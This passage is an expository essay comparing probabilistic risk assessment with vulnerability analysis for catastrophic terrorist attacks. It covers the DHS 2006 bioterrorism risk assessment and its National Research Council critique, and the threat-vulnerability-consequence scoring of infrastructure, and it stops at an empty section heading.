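# Risk assessment and vulnerability analysis when the likelihood of a catastrophic attack cannot be estimated

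## What the two methods ask, and what it means to lack a likelihood

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and vulnerability analysis are two methods for deciding what to protect against disaster and how much to spend on it. In a PRA, an analyst lists the ways things could go wrong, estimates the probability and consequences of each, and combines them into a measure of risk. In a vulnerability analysis, the analyst assumes a given kind of attack, then works out whether it would succeed and how much damage it would do, without considering how likely anyone is to attempt it.

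PRA has an obvious advantage for house fires and pump failures because they happen often enough to count. But terrorist releases of pathogens and thefts of nuclear weapons have almost no precedent, the people who might carry them out can watch the defences and change their plans, and specialists disagree about the odds. Governments still have to decide how much vaccine to stockpile and how many guards to hire.

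### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers developed much of the method for reactors in the 1970s. The definition that most analysts still start from belongs to two consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They held that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers fill a table with one row per scenario, and the risk is the whole table:

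R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1 to N

Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it causes. Kaplan and Garrick added a row for "other", with its own probability, to allow for scenarios nobody has thought of.

The probabilities often come from an event tree, a branching diagram that follows a scenario step by step. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) gives an example. An attacker has to get past the guards, who fail to stop the attack with probability 0.1, and past the security equipment, which fails with probability 0.3. If the two failures are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If they are not, for example because the guards rely on the same alarms, the second number has to be the probability that the equipment fails given that the guards have failed.

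The 0.03 is the chance that an attack succeeds once it is under way. To get the chance of a successful attack this year, the analyst must multiply it by the chance that someone attacks this year, which is hard to estimate. Garrick's *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Perspective of QMU*, an appendix to a National Academies report on predicting how nuclear weapons perform, traces accidents back to the behaviour of components and equipment. For terrorism, the tree ends instead in the terrorist's decision to launch an attack.

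Once the table is full, the simplest summary is the expected loss, which is each probability times its damage, added up:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

A textbook page from TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives likelihood multiplied by harm as an often-used definition of risk, with units such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick disliked this definition because it makes a rare catastrophe look the same as a common nuisance, when they thought the two were plainly different. They preferred a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a recent defence of the method, Paté-Cornell (2025) agrees that the average is not enough for a decision maker who worries most about the extremes. The complaint that PRA just multiplies likelihood by harm therefore describes much of the practice accurately but is somewhat unfair to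 the theory. However, the curve requires the same probabilities, so it doesn't help someone who cannot supply them.

### Vulnerability analysis

The word "vulnerability" has two meanings here. In everyday use it means a weakness, such as an unlocked gate or a power station that depends on a single transformer. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it this way in its glossary. DHS gives both that meaning and a numerical one, the likelihood that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it. Analysts use the numerical sense when they multiply threat by vulnerability by consequence, and the 0.03 above is a vulnerability in that sense. A security team can find many weaknesses without producing such a number. In a keynote talk, David Alderson, an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, described many separate notions of vulnerability, which often lead to different conclusions about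 the same system (Alderson 2024).

Some of Alderson's colleagues had worked out one version in detail. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, built attacker–defender models of oil reserves, border patrols and power grids. In the basic model the attacker moves first and disables some parts of the system. The operator then runs what is left as cheaply as possible. The attacker, foreseeing this, picks the attack that leaves the operator worst off:

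maximise over x in X ( minimise over y in Y(x) of c·y )

In this formula, x is the attack plan and X is the set of attacks the attacker has the resources to carry out. The operator's choices are y, and Y(x) is the set of choices still available after the attack. The costs c include penalties for customers who are not supplied. For an oil pipeline, X might be every way of cutting at most T segments, where T is the number of squads the terrorists can field. A larger version adds an earlier step in which the defender chooses which parts to harden.

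The model uses no probabilities. Brown and colleagues also assumed that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the system, for two reasons. First, an attacker who knows less can do no more damage than the model predicts, so any error from this assumption overstates the damage. Second, the knowledge may not be hard to get. A captured al Qaeda manual said that public sources provide at least 80 percent of the information needed about an enemy, and in their own exercises the researchers often found all of it in such sources.

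They criticized the engineering habit of treating failures as random. A grid that survives the loss of any one line may look robust because two lines rarely fail together by chance, but an attacker who wants to cause a blackout will cut both. They concluded that civilian planners should learn to plan for what is possible and rely less on subjective judgements about what is likely.

### Three reasons a likelihood may be missing

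People who say that the probability of an attack cannot be estimated may mean different things. In *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* (2019), Schabacker, Levy and colleagues attributed the problem to the lack of historical data, the fact that future attacks will probably not resemble past ones, and the difficulty of judging what attackers intend and can do. When choosing a method, it helps to distinguish between scarce data, an attacker who reacts, and disagreement among experts.

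When data are scarce, the range of plausible likelihoods is wide. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives the example of a hundred mice that receive a low dose of a chemical, with none falling ill. This result all but rules out an illness rate of one in ten, but the rate could still be one in a thousand or one in a million, and telling those apart would take thousands of mice. A few decades without a catastrophic attack leave similar uncertainty. There is still a true rate to estimate, and more years or more near misses would narrow the range.

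An adaptive attacker, who observes the defences and changes plans, creates a problem that more data may not fix. Suppose two office buildings are equally attractive targets and an analyst gives each a 1 percent chance of attack this year. A barrier around one of them seems to halve the combined chance of attack. But if the attacker drives to the other building instead, the combined chance is unchanged and the unprotected building now faces 2 percent. DHS calls this threat shifting, and notes that the attacker may lose time, spend more or risk discovery by shifting, so the barrier can still be worth something. The barrier can also push the attacker towards a worse attack. In both cases, the probability depends on the decision it was supposed to inform, so a single number fixed before anyone chooses the defence is the wrong kind of input.

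Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, who defended PRA for terrorism, accepted that adaptation was a major challenge. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, went further. Attackers often know things that defenders do not, they argued, so defenders cannot produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on that knowledge. If a gang has found an unlocked gate that the owner believes is locked, the owner's experts can reason perfectly from what they know and still put the attack in the wrong place. (An attacker who does not choose rationally raises further difficulties.)

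When experts disagree, there are too many estimates of the likelihood. Paté-Cornell lists the usual remedies: weighting the experts by credibility, picking one of them, or bringing them together to compare their evidence and mental models. The last seems best, since it may reveal why they disagree. Averaging their estimates can make the decision depend on the choice of averaging rule, about which the experts have no special knowledge. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 1,000. If a precaution is worth its cost only above 1 in 500, it is worth buying under the first average but not under the second.

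Catastrophic terrorism tends to have all three problems, and fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the others. For example, another decade of records would do little about an attacker who reads the security plan, and a panel whose members agree on a probability of 1 in 1,000 may just share the same guess.

### The Bayesian reply

Kaplan and Garrick argued that probability is meant for situations with insufficient data, where "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." They used "frequency" for how often something happens in repeated trials, and "probability" for a degree of belief. To give such beliefs a scale, they imagined a blind draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that the draw will give you 632 or less, and you can hold the same confidence about a horse race or a war.

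Paté-Cornell makes the same case today. When an event has never occurred, the analyst breaks it into steps and multiplies the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first, and so on, drawing on tests, similar systems and expert opinion. Kaplan and Garrick also denied that the result has to depend on the analyst's personality. They borrowed a principle from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that two beings with the same background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. This principle describes idealised reasoners, but real experts on terrorism seldom have the same knowledge. Some of it is secret, and the most important part may be known only to the attacker.

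The reply seems right about what people can state, since anyone can say whether they would rather bet on an attack this year or on drawing coupon number 1. Whether the resulting number is good enough to act on depends on the decision. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, its break-even probability, the likelihood above which it is worth the cost, is 1 in 1,000. If the analyst's range runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the precaution is clearly worth the cost and nobody needs a better estimate. If the range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, the middle of it is still a degree of belief, but a poor guide. A strict Bayesian would act on the average over the range, but that average would depend almost entirely on how much weight the top end gets, which nobody knows.

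Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk replaces each single probability with a spread of possible frequencies. This lets the decision maker see how large the uncertainty is, but the definition offers no guidance on what to do when it is large.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Formal risk assessments and nuclear arms control* describes Martin Hellman and Vinton Cerf's argument that the consequences of nuclear war are plainly unacceptable, so governments should reduce its likelihood without waiting to calculate it. This is a strong reason to act, but it is less useful for choosing between two measures or deciding when to stop spending. The article itself suggests that where numbers are too hard to estimate, analysts can rank events as more or less likely, and that drawing the tree may expose an overlooked scenario even if nobody fills in the probabilities.

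### A power grid with three possible blackouts

Suppose, though, that the probabilities are known exactly. The two methods can still give different advice, as Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, showed with a made-up community power grid. The grid has four states. Most of the time, with probability 0.849, it works. Otherwise one of three blackouts occurs, which Eisenberg and Alderson measured in megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity that customers fail to receive:

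- a frequent blackout of 15 MWh, with probability 0.10
- a rare blackout of 1,000 MWh, with probability 0.001
- a fairly likely blackout of 20 MWh, with probability 0.05

The expected loss is 0.10 × 15 + 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.5 MWh. The owner can pay for one repair, and each repair would prevent one of the blackouts.

| Repair | Expected loss (MWh) | Worst case (MWh) | Probability of losing 20 MWh or more |
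|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1,000 | 0.051 |
| Remove the 15 MWh blackout | 2.0 | 1,000 | 0.051 |
| Remove the 1,000 MWh blackout | 2.5 | 20 | 0.050 |
| Remove the 20 MWh blackout | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

An owner who wants the lowest expected loss should remove the 15 MWh blackout. If the goal is the mildest worst case, the owner should remove the 1,000 MWh blackout, which leaves 20 MWh as the worst. The last column is a reliability measure, which counts failures above a threshold regardless of severity. By that measure, the best choice is to remove the 20 MWh blackout.

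Eisenberg and Alderson picked these numbers so that each repair would be the best on one measure. The example therefore proves that the measures can conflict, but not how often they do in real grids. It also shows that a small change in the probability of the rare blackout can change the expected-loss recommendation. If that probability were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the blackout would contribute 2.0 MWh to the total and become the best thing to fix. The recommendation changes at 0.0015, and hardly anyone could tell 1 in 1,000 from 1.5 in 1,000 for an event that has never happened.

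The worst-case answer has the opposite fault, because it stays the same whether the rare blackout has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. An owner who followed it strictly would spend the whole budget on the worst event anyone could describe and accept the 15 MWh blackout indefinitely.

### Probability and possibility

Eisenberg and Alderson's explanation is that the two measures represent likelihood as different kinds of quantity. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one scenario more probable makes the others less so, and the analyst combines them by adding. Possibilities, from a branch of mathematics called possibility theory, have no fixed total, so raising one need not lower the others. A burglar, for example, may be fully able to use both the door and the window. The most plausible state gets the value 1, every other state gets a value relative to it, and the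 analyst combines them by taking the largest.

In the grid example, the conversion divides each probability by the largest, 0.849. Normal operation therefore becomes 1, the 15 MWh blackout becomes 0.10 / 0.849, or about 0.12, the 20 MWh blackout becomes 0.06, and the 1,000 MWh blackout becomes 0.0012. Eisenberg and Alderson also allow analysts to assign possibilities independently, including to events with no data behind them, where they think a probability would be spurious. In 1997, however, Kaplan listed possibility theory among several newer theories invented to fix "alleged deficiencies" in probability, and added that he did not think there were any.

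In practice, nobody can search every conceivable scenario for the worst one, because somebody can always imagine something worse. The analyst has to set a cut-off and ignore any scenario that does not exceed it. Eisenberg and Alderson tried a cut-off of 0.001 for both probability and possibility. The rare blackout's probability is not above 0.001, so it drops out of the expected loss, which falls from 3.5 to 2.5 MWh even though the grid is unchanged. Its possibility is 0.0012, so it stays in the worst-case analysis. This difference exists only for the narrow range of cut-offs between 0.001 and about 0.0012.

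A slightly higher cut-off gives stronger evidence that worst-case analysis does not avoid likelihood. At 0.002, the rare blackout is excluded from the worst-case analysis too. The worst remaining event is the 20 MWh blackout, so the recommended repair becomes the one for that blackout. This change comes entirely from the analyst's judgment of which events are too unlikely to consider, since the grid is the same. Because the analyst sets the cut-off before the search begins, as Eisenberg and Alderson point out, its effect on the decision is easy to miss.

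PRA has the same weakness when its users consider nothing rarer than, say, a hundred-year storm. Paté-Cornell advises anyone who leaves out a rare but grave event to at least do so explicitly. In attacker–defender models, the cut-off is usually an attack budget, such as the number of components the attacker can disable at once. Eisenberg and Alderson report that for many systems a small change in this number produces a completely different list of critical components. Brown and colleagues admitted that the defender may be guessing at the attacker's resources, and recommended solving the model for a range of budgets and then applying some common sense. This is sensible, but the range still needs an upper limit. An analyst who models up to three squads of attackers, and never thirty, has judged thirty too unlikely to include, even without stating a probability.

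## The US bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006

An analyst who uses PRA has to express such judgements as numbers. In 2006 DHS did this for bioterrorism, using thousands of probabilities that ranged from a group's decision to attack to the public health response. The anthrax attacks of 2001 had raised fears that the country was vulnerable, but the government could not prepare equally for every disease. A presidential directive of April 2004 therefore told DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness. The officials who would use the results asked DHS to rank the agents (the bacteria, viruses and toxins an attacker might use) by risk.

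DHS hired Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to carry out the assessment and asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In 2008 the council's committee told DHS to correct the assessment's faults before basing decisions on it. The assessment is classified, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from the committee and from DHS's long rebuttal.

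### How the assessment worked

DHS borrowed the method from reactor safety studies and built an event tree with 17 stages. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, the first three covered how often groups would start an attack, what they would target and which of 28 agents they would pick. Later stages covered how the group obtained and prepared the agent and carried out the attack, and whether the authorities stopped it at any of several points. The last stage covered whether anyone detected the release. Separate models then estimated how many people would die.

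Every branch had a probability, including those representing a choice by the terrorists or the government. Groups of experts agreed on an expected probability for each branch, and apparently also on a low and a high value, which the analysts turned into a spread of possible probabilities. The committee understood that most of the experts worked for Battelle, while DHS said that the judgements about terrorists came from the intelligence agencies.

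The analysts modeled each agent separately. A computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from the experts' probability distributions and worked through the tree once for each set. One agent had 1,184 scenarios and another had 192,928. If terrorists had chosen a given agent, a typical scenario had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ and would kill tens of thousands of people. A scenario with that probability and 20,000 deaths would add 10⁻¹⁰ × 20,000 = 0.000002 expected deaths to the agent's risk, which was the sum of these products over all its scenarios.

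DHS reported these sums only in normalised form. It divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all 28, so that the results added up to 1. If there were only three agents, with 600, 300 and 100 expected deaths, officials would see 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Errors, detail and missing totals

The committee found a plain mathematical mistake in the stage that allowed for repeated attacks. Suppose a group has succeeded once, each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the group stops at its first failure. The expected number of successful attacks is then

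1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.9, the correct answer is 10, but the formula in DHS's report gave 1.25. After the committee pointed this out, Battelle offered a new formula, which gave 91. The council wanted DHS to drop the stage because the country would change its defences after a first attack, and the other probabilities in the tree would no longer apply.

DHS (2008), in a technical review of the committee's draft, called the original formula a typographical error and the only real mistake the committee had found. It also said the mistake did not affect the results, because the formula changed only the frequency of attacks and its effect cancelled out when DHS divided by the total. This seems right, but the defence is awkward because it relies on the normalisation that the committee wanted DHS to abandon.

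The committee objected to normalising because it hides how large the risk is. It imagined a cheap alarm for biological agents which, together with quick quarantine, cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. In the three-agent example, they would fall to 200, 100 and 33, but officials would still see 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. DHS replied that the White House had asked for relative risk and was happy with it, and that the normalisation could be removed at the push of a button. DHS could do that, but a reader without the total could not. Relative risk can help officials decide which agents to work on first, but not how much to spend overall, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that DHS's work did not show how bioterrorism compared with other threats.

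The committee also thought the models were more detailed than the data could support. Its main example was a contagion model that divides people into four groups (susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered) and tracks their movement between them, which requires figures that nobody has for many of the diseases. DHS answered that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. The 2006 assessment had used this kind of model for only the 6 contagious agents, and the briefing that the committee criticized was about plans for 2008. DHS also showed that parts of the committee's draft closely matched an email from an outside epidemiologist who had heard most of that briefing. DHS's argument seems stronger on this point, at least for the 2006 assessment.

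The council and DHS also disagreed about the spreads in the experts' estimates. The council proved that the spreads don't change the expected result. If an expert thinks the chance of some step is 10 percent but that it could be anywhere from 5 to 15, the analyst can use 10 and get the same answer. DHS said the spreads were meant to show how uncertain the ranking was, and that without them officials would have taken a list from 1 to 28 as sound. Both claims are true. Kaplan and Garrick had wanted spreads in the definition of risk for roughly DHS's reason.

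### Terrorist choices as outputs

The most important criticism was that the tree treated terrorists' choice of a target or an agent as a random event, like the failure of a pump. Experts set the probability beforehand, and the rest of the analysis could not change it. The committee pointed out that if scientists discovered an agent was far more or less effective than they had thought, the estimated deaths would change but the estimated probability of terrorists choosing it would not. The council concluded that for decisions this complex, the probability that an attacker chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input."

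A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose an attack with agent A would kill 1,000 people and an attack with agent B would kill 400, and experts think terrorists are equally likely to use either. A vaccine against A would cut its death toll to 200, and a vaccine against B would cut its death toll to 100.

| Vaccines in stock | Expected deaths if the choice is fixed at 50/50 | Deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier agent |
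|---|---|---|
| Neither | 700 | 1,000 |
| A only | 300 | 400 |
| B only | 550 | 1,000 |
| Both | 150 | 200 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine against B saves 150 lives per attack, whether or not the government also has the vaccine against A. If the attackers can see the stockpile and want to kill as many people as possible, the vaccine against B saves nobody on its own, because they would use A anyway. Once the government has the vaccine against A, the attackers switch to B, and adding the vaccine against B saves 200 lives. The government's purchase raises the probability that they choose B from 0 to 1, which can be worked out without expert estimates.

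The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offers three ways to do this with realistic problems. DHS could keep its tree but have the terrorists take whichever branch leads to the most expected damage. It could use the larger version of Brown and colleagues' attacker–defender model, in which the government invests first. Or it could solve a game many times with randomly drawn consequences and count how often each choice comes out best, so that the results still show an option that is nearly the worst threat. The committee was partly recommending its own members' work, since Brown sat on it and its chairman, Gregory Parnell, had been promoting the first model at conferences.

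DHS had asked the committee about alternatives to probability theory, such as fuzzy logic and possibility theory. The committee answered that probability theory was suited to the task and that no alternative was needed. In the revised tree, probabilities would still describe events the terrorists do not control, such as whether the authorities catch them.

The committee also thought that searching for weaknesses would not be enough. It liked red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win, as a fairly cheap way for officials to learn what they have overlooked. But red teaming does not show whether the next million dollars should go to vaccines or detectors, and the committee recommended it as a check on the other models.

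Still, the committee's advice would have moved the assessment some way towards vulnerability analysis. It told DHS to delete the first stage of the tree, the frequency with which groups start attacks. The assessment would then estimate the harm to expect from an attack that somebody has decided to make, which is enough for choosing between two vaccines. Officials who wanted to compare bioterrorism with influenza would need an estimate of deaths per year, which requires a frequency. The advice therefore fits poorly with the committee's complaint about normalisation.

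Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, tried to persuade a wider audience with an analogy to September 11. They argued that experts using DHS's method would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of planes as weapons, and that multiplying these by the deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The argument is weak as it stands, because any attack described that precisely is improbable, and PRA allows for this by adding up all the other ways an attack could happen. The analogy works better as a warning about rankings. Al-Qaeda chose a plan that it expected to work, and experts who had not thought of the plan would have ranked it near the bottom.

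### What the attacker knows

The best argument in DHS's rebuttal was that terrorists do not know which choices would kill the most people. A biological attack has many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and the US government could not always predict the outcome even after a decade of building models. To model the terrorists' decision, an analyst would have to know what they believe each option would achieve. Intelligence agencies have even less evidence about those beliefs than about what terrorists are doing.

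The committee accepted that its approach was conservative. If the attackers have some aim other than killing people, it reasoned, the defender does better than the model predicts. This is fair for the total number of deaths, but it is less reassuring when the purpose is to rank agents. A model that sends every attacker to the deadliest agent may leave the others with little or no weight. If real groups use whatever they can get, the government may buy the wrong vaccine. (Whether real attackers maximise damage is an empirical question, on which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo offers some evidence.)

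DHS also denied that it had ignored the terrorists' intelligence. It said its experts had discussed the groups' aims and reasoning before giving their probabilities, and that Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had argued at a 2007 meeting that this approach could work. The committee said it had seen no evidence that the experts had analysed the whole decision. Such an analysis seems infeasible with so many branches.

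As further support, DHS cited a simpler analysis, run in parallel, that scored the agents on several criteria and confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the ranking. This agreement suggests that the ranking did not depend much on the details of the tree, and that DHS may not have needed 17 stages. It is weaker evidence that the ranking was correct, because DHS produced both analyses and could have made the same mistakes about terrorists in each.

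### Ezell and colleagues' defence

Ezell and colleagues made a fuller case for PRA in 2010. They had a stake in the debate, since Bennett, a coauthor, had managed the assessment for DHS, and Ezell and another coauthor, Detlof von Winterfeldt, had surveyed experts and literature for the department's rebuttal.

Their answer to the problem of adaptation was that experts can give probabilities conditional on present defences. Instead of asking how likely terrorists are to choose some target, the analyst asks how likely they are to choose it given the guards and detectors now in place, and asks again when these change. This works well enough for a snapshot. It is much harder when officials are comparing things they might buy, because each combination of purchases needs its own set of answers. Ten possible measures make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the experts had needed to supply thousands of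 probabilities for just one. (Brown and Cox's objection about what only the attacker knows applies here too.)

They also argued that relative judgements are easier than absolute ones. Someone who has no idea how likely an attack is this year may still have good reasons to think a group would find one weapon more attractive than another. This is plausible, and probably the best defence of DHS's decision to report relative risk. But relative judgements aren't enough to determine whether the probability of an attack exceeds a precaution's break-even probability, because that requires an absolute judgement.

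Finally, they argued that words are more misleading than numbers as a way to express uncertainty. The classic example comes from *Words of Estimative Probability* by Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved US intelligence estimates. In March 1951 the board warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

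Kent and a colleague responded with a table that gave phrases numerical meanings. "Probable", for example, meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. Some of his fellow analysts laughed at it, and others, whom he called the poets, thought it gave language a false precision.

The story is good evidence that words can hide a disagreement even from the people who disagree. If the board had been forced to write a number, its members would have discovered that they disagreed, but not who was right. Averaging their answers would have produced a figure near 50 percent without adding any knowledge of Soviet plans.

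Kent also wrote that intelligence officers often had no evidence to support any odds, sometimes because the other side had not yet made up its mind. In such cases, he advised them to say only that the event was possible, in the hope that readers would make contingency plans. DHS's experts were often in a similar position, but the tree had no way to record an event as possible without giving it odds.

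### Later versions

In October 2008, DHS (2008) publicly promised that future versions would adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable". For the 2008 assessment, it had already corrected the formula for repeated attacks and added indirect economic losses and damage to farming and the environment to the direct harm it counted. It still reported relative risk, using a new method that DHS said Pollock had helped to develop in 2006, before his committee condemned reporting risk that way. It also planned to begin work on models of terrorists' decisions in the 2009 budget year. Parnell and colleagues thought that none of the changes in the 2008 version answered the committee's objections to the method.

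The experts' role changed as well. *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that DHS had shown the 2006 assessment to the health department only after drafting it. DHS had since set up working groups of specialists from several agencies, which met between monthly and quarterly to examine results and request further studies. Another group, from the intelligence agencies, reviewed threat information. DHS had also begun to produce chemical, radiological and nuclear assessments, and an integrated one covering these and biological agents. The council had advised against extending the 2006 method to other weapons. By 2011, DHS had completed seven assessments, but it still had no written procedures for preparing them with other departments.

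The results did not always reach their intended users. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments*, a summary of another GAO report, planners drew directly on the assessments for 2 of 12 DHS response plans and used them as background for 7 more.

DHS also uses the bioterrorism assessment, more modestly, to choose laboratory research. GAO later reported that officials look for data that are very uncertain and strongly affect the estimated consequences, and that a DHS laboratory plans experiments to fill those gaps. The laboratory's results had updated the data on eight agents since 2010. This seems a sensible use of the model, because experiments can improve estimates of how an agent behaves but can do little to improve estimates of what terrorists will choose.

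For drugs and vaccines, the government also relies on what DHS calls material threat assessments. Analysts assume a plausible, high-consequence attack with a particular agent and estimate how many people it would expose. GAO counted 17 of these assessments by 2011. DHS uses them to decide which agents threaten national security. The health department uses the exposure figures to estimate how many people would fall ill or die, as a step towards deciding which medicines the country needs and how many doses. This approach is closer to vulnerability analysis than to PRA, although someone still has to judge that the attack is plausible.

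## Scoring infrastructure by threat, vulnerability and consequence

DHS also had to rank power stations, dams, ports and chemical plants, and there are far too many of these to give each its own 17-stage event tree. More than 29,000 sites reported holding dangerous chemicals in large quantities, for example. For infrastructure, DHS and other agencies therefore used a formula with three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

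Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack would succeed, and consequence is the damage a successful attack would do. Risk is the product of the three. If a refinery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attempted truck bombing this year, an attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding, and a successful bombing would kill 50 people, the risk is 0.001 × 0.4 × 50 = 0.02 deaths per year. Riedman (2026), in the newsletter article *New risk assessment model*, calls this formula standard across security and emergency management, though he thinks there is a better way.

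### The case for the formula

Henry Willis and three colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, made the case for the formula in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005). DHS had given $675 million to 50 urban areas in the 2004 budget year, and critics complained that it had not divided the money according to risk. Part of the problem was that people meant different things by risk. Some meant how much terrorists wanted to attack a city, others how exposed its infrastructure was, and others how many people would die. The formula includes all three, as threat, vulnerability and consequence.

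The RAND researchers defined threat for a specific target, kind of attack and period, and consequence as the expected damage if an attack causes any. With vulnerability defined as above, the product of the three is exactly the expected loss.

They saw two advantages in the formula. It puts very different targets in the same units, so an official can compare the injuries expected each year from bombs at an airport with those at an electrical substation. It also matches each factor to a kind of policy: intelligence work reduces the threat, guards and barriers reduce the vulnerability, and emergency services reduce the consequences.

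The researchers thought threat was probably the most uncertain factor, and they warned that money does not always do the most good where the risk is highest. New York may face more risk than Des Moines, but a dollar might prevent more harm in Des Moines. They also advised against relying on a single best estimate, so they took three sets of estimates from a commercial insurance model, each with a different outlook on the threat, and combined them into one set of risk shares for the cities that kept underestimates small. In their simulations, a city's population weighted by its density worked fairly well as a simple substitute, while population alone was not much better than dividing the risk among cities at random. The simulations started from the insurance model's figures, so they compare the indicators with that model, including its errors, rather than with real attacks.

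### RAMCAP

ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, turned the formula into a procedure called Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP). According to its *All-Hazards Risk and Resilience* (2009), more than a hundred executives at a White House conference in 2002 asked for a consistent way to compare risks within and between industries. ASME designed RAMCAP so that a site's own staff could finish it within a week.

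*Towards a Comparable Cross-Sector Risk Analysis* (White, Burkhart and colleagues, 2016) describes the method's seven steps. A site's staff list its important assets, match them with a standard set of 41 attacks and natural hazards, and estimate the consequence, vulnerability and threat for each pair. They then multiply the three, allow for how well the site could recover, and compare countermeasures by how much risk each removes per dollar. Because every site uses the same 41 scenarios, officials can in principle compare the risk at a dam with the risk at a refinery. The staff are supposed to assume the "worst reasonable consequences", but they decide for themselves what is reasonable.

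*Nuclear Power Plant Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* (2005) reports on an early trial at three nuclear sites by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. Two facilitators spent two days at each site with the plant's staff. The threats they considered were up to 16 standard attacks supplied by DHS. For each attack, they looked for the scenario with the worst reasonable consequences and put its consequences and vulnerability into broad categories on logarithmic scales. The lowest category of economic loss covered everything up to $100 million.

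The teams did not estimate how likely the attacks were. EPRI said that nobody had developed an acceptable method for doing so, and the plants could not see the secret intelligence. DHS was supposed to add the likelihoods later. The plants therefore received something close to a vulnerability analysis. It was still useful to them because it identified changes to procedures and minor fortifications that the owners thought worthwhile.

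Leaving out the threat was common. A review in DomPrep, a trade publication on emergency preparedness, found that five of the six tools that measured the factors on proper numerical scales set the likelihood of the event to 1, and argued that this distorts decisions. The objection is fair when officials are comparing sites, since a famous bridge and an obscure one of the same design would get the same score. It matters less to the owner of a single plant who wants to know which door to reinforce. ASME later offered three ways to handle the missing likelihood, including calculating the break-even probability of a countermeasure.

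RAMCAP did not last long as national policy. The government's 2006 infrastructure plan recommended it, but the 2009 and 2013 plans did not mention it. By 2016 White and colleagues knew of nobody using it, although it remained the basis of a standard for water utilities. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, a summary by the DHS agency for infrastructure security, calls it "more of an academic process".

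### The 2010 review

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gave the formula qualified approval. The committee thought that threat, vulnerability and consequence were a suitable way to break up the problem and organise information, and that multiplying them worked well for natural hazards. For a flood, records show how often the river reaches a given height, engineers can estimate the chance that the levee fails at that height, and surveys of buildings give the damage. The strength of the levee does not affect how high the river rises, but a terrorist may choose a target because it is weak. The committee concluded that for terrorism the product was "not an adequate calculation tool".

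DHS's practice was worse than the theory. FEMA, its emergency management agency, set vulnerability to 1 when it awarded grants because it lacked the staff to study every applicant. For most grants, it gave threat a weight of 20 percent and consequence 80 percent. Consequence depended mainly on population, and the committee observed that the formula therefore more or less ranked places by population. The RAND researchers had found population to be a very weak guide.

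Other DHS offices produced numbers that were far too precise. In an invented example for downtown Chicago, a group of sites scored 52.48 before security improvements and 68.78 afterwards, which the presenters called "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee could not work out what had fallen by 31 percent. It added that if the scores were accurate only to within 20 percent, the first could be 63 and the second 55, reversing the result.

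The committee did find that the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey had successfully used a DHS scoring tool to plan protection against a bomb at one of its facilities. A computer simulation of the blast showed more damage than the authority's engineers had expected, and its leaders then chose a set of reinforcements they could afford. This is good evidence for structured analysis but weaker evidence for the formula, because the surprise was the blast damage, which does not depend on how likely the bomb is.

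### Factors that move together

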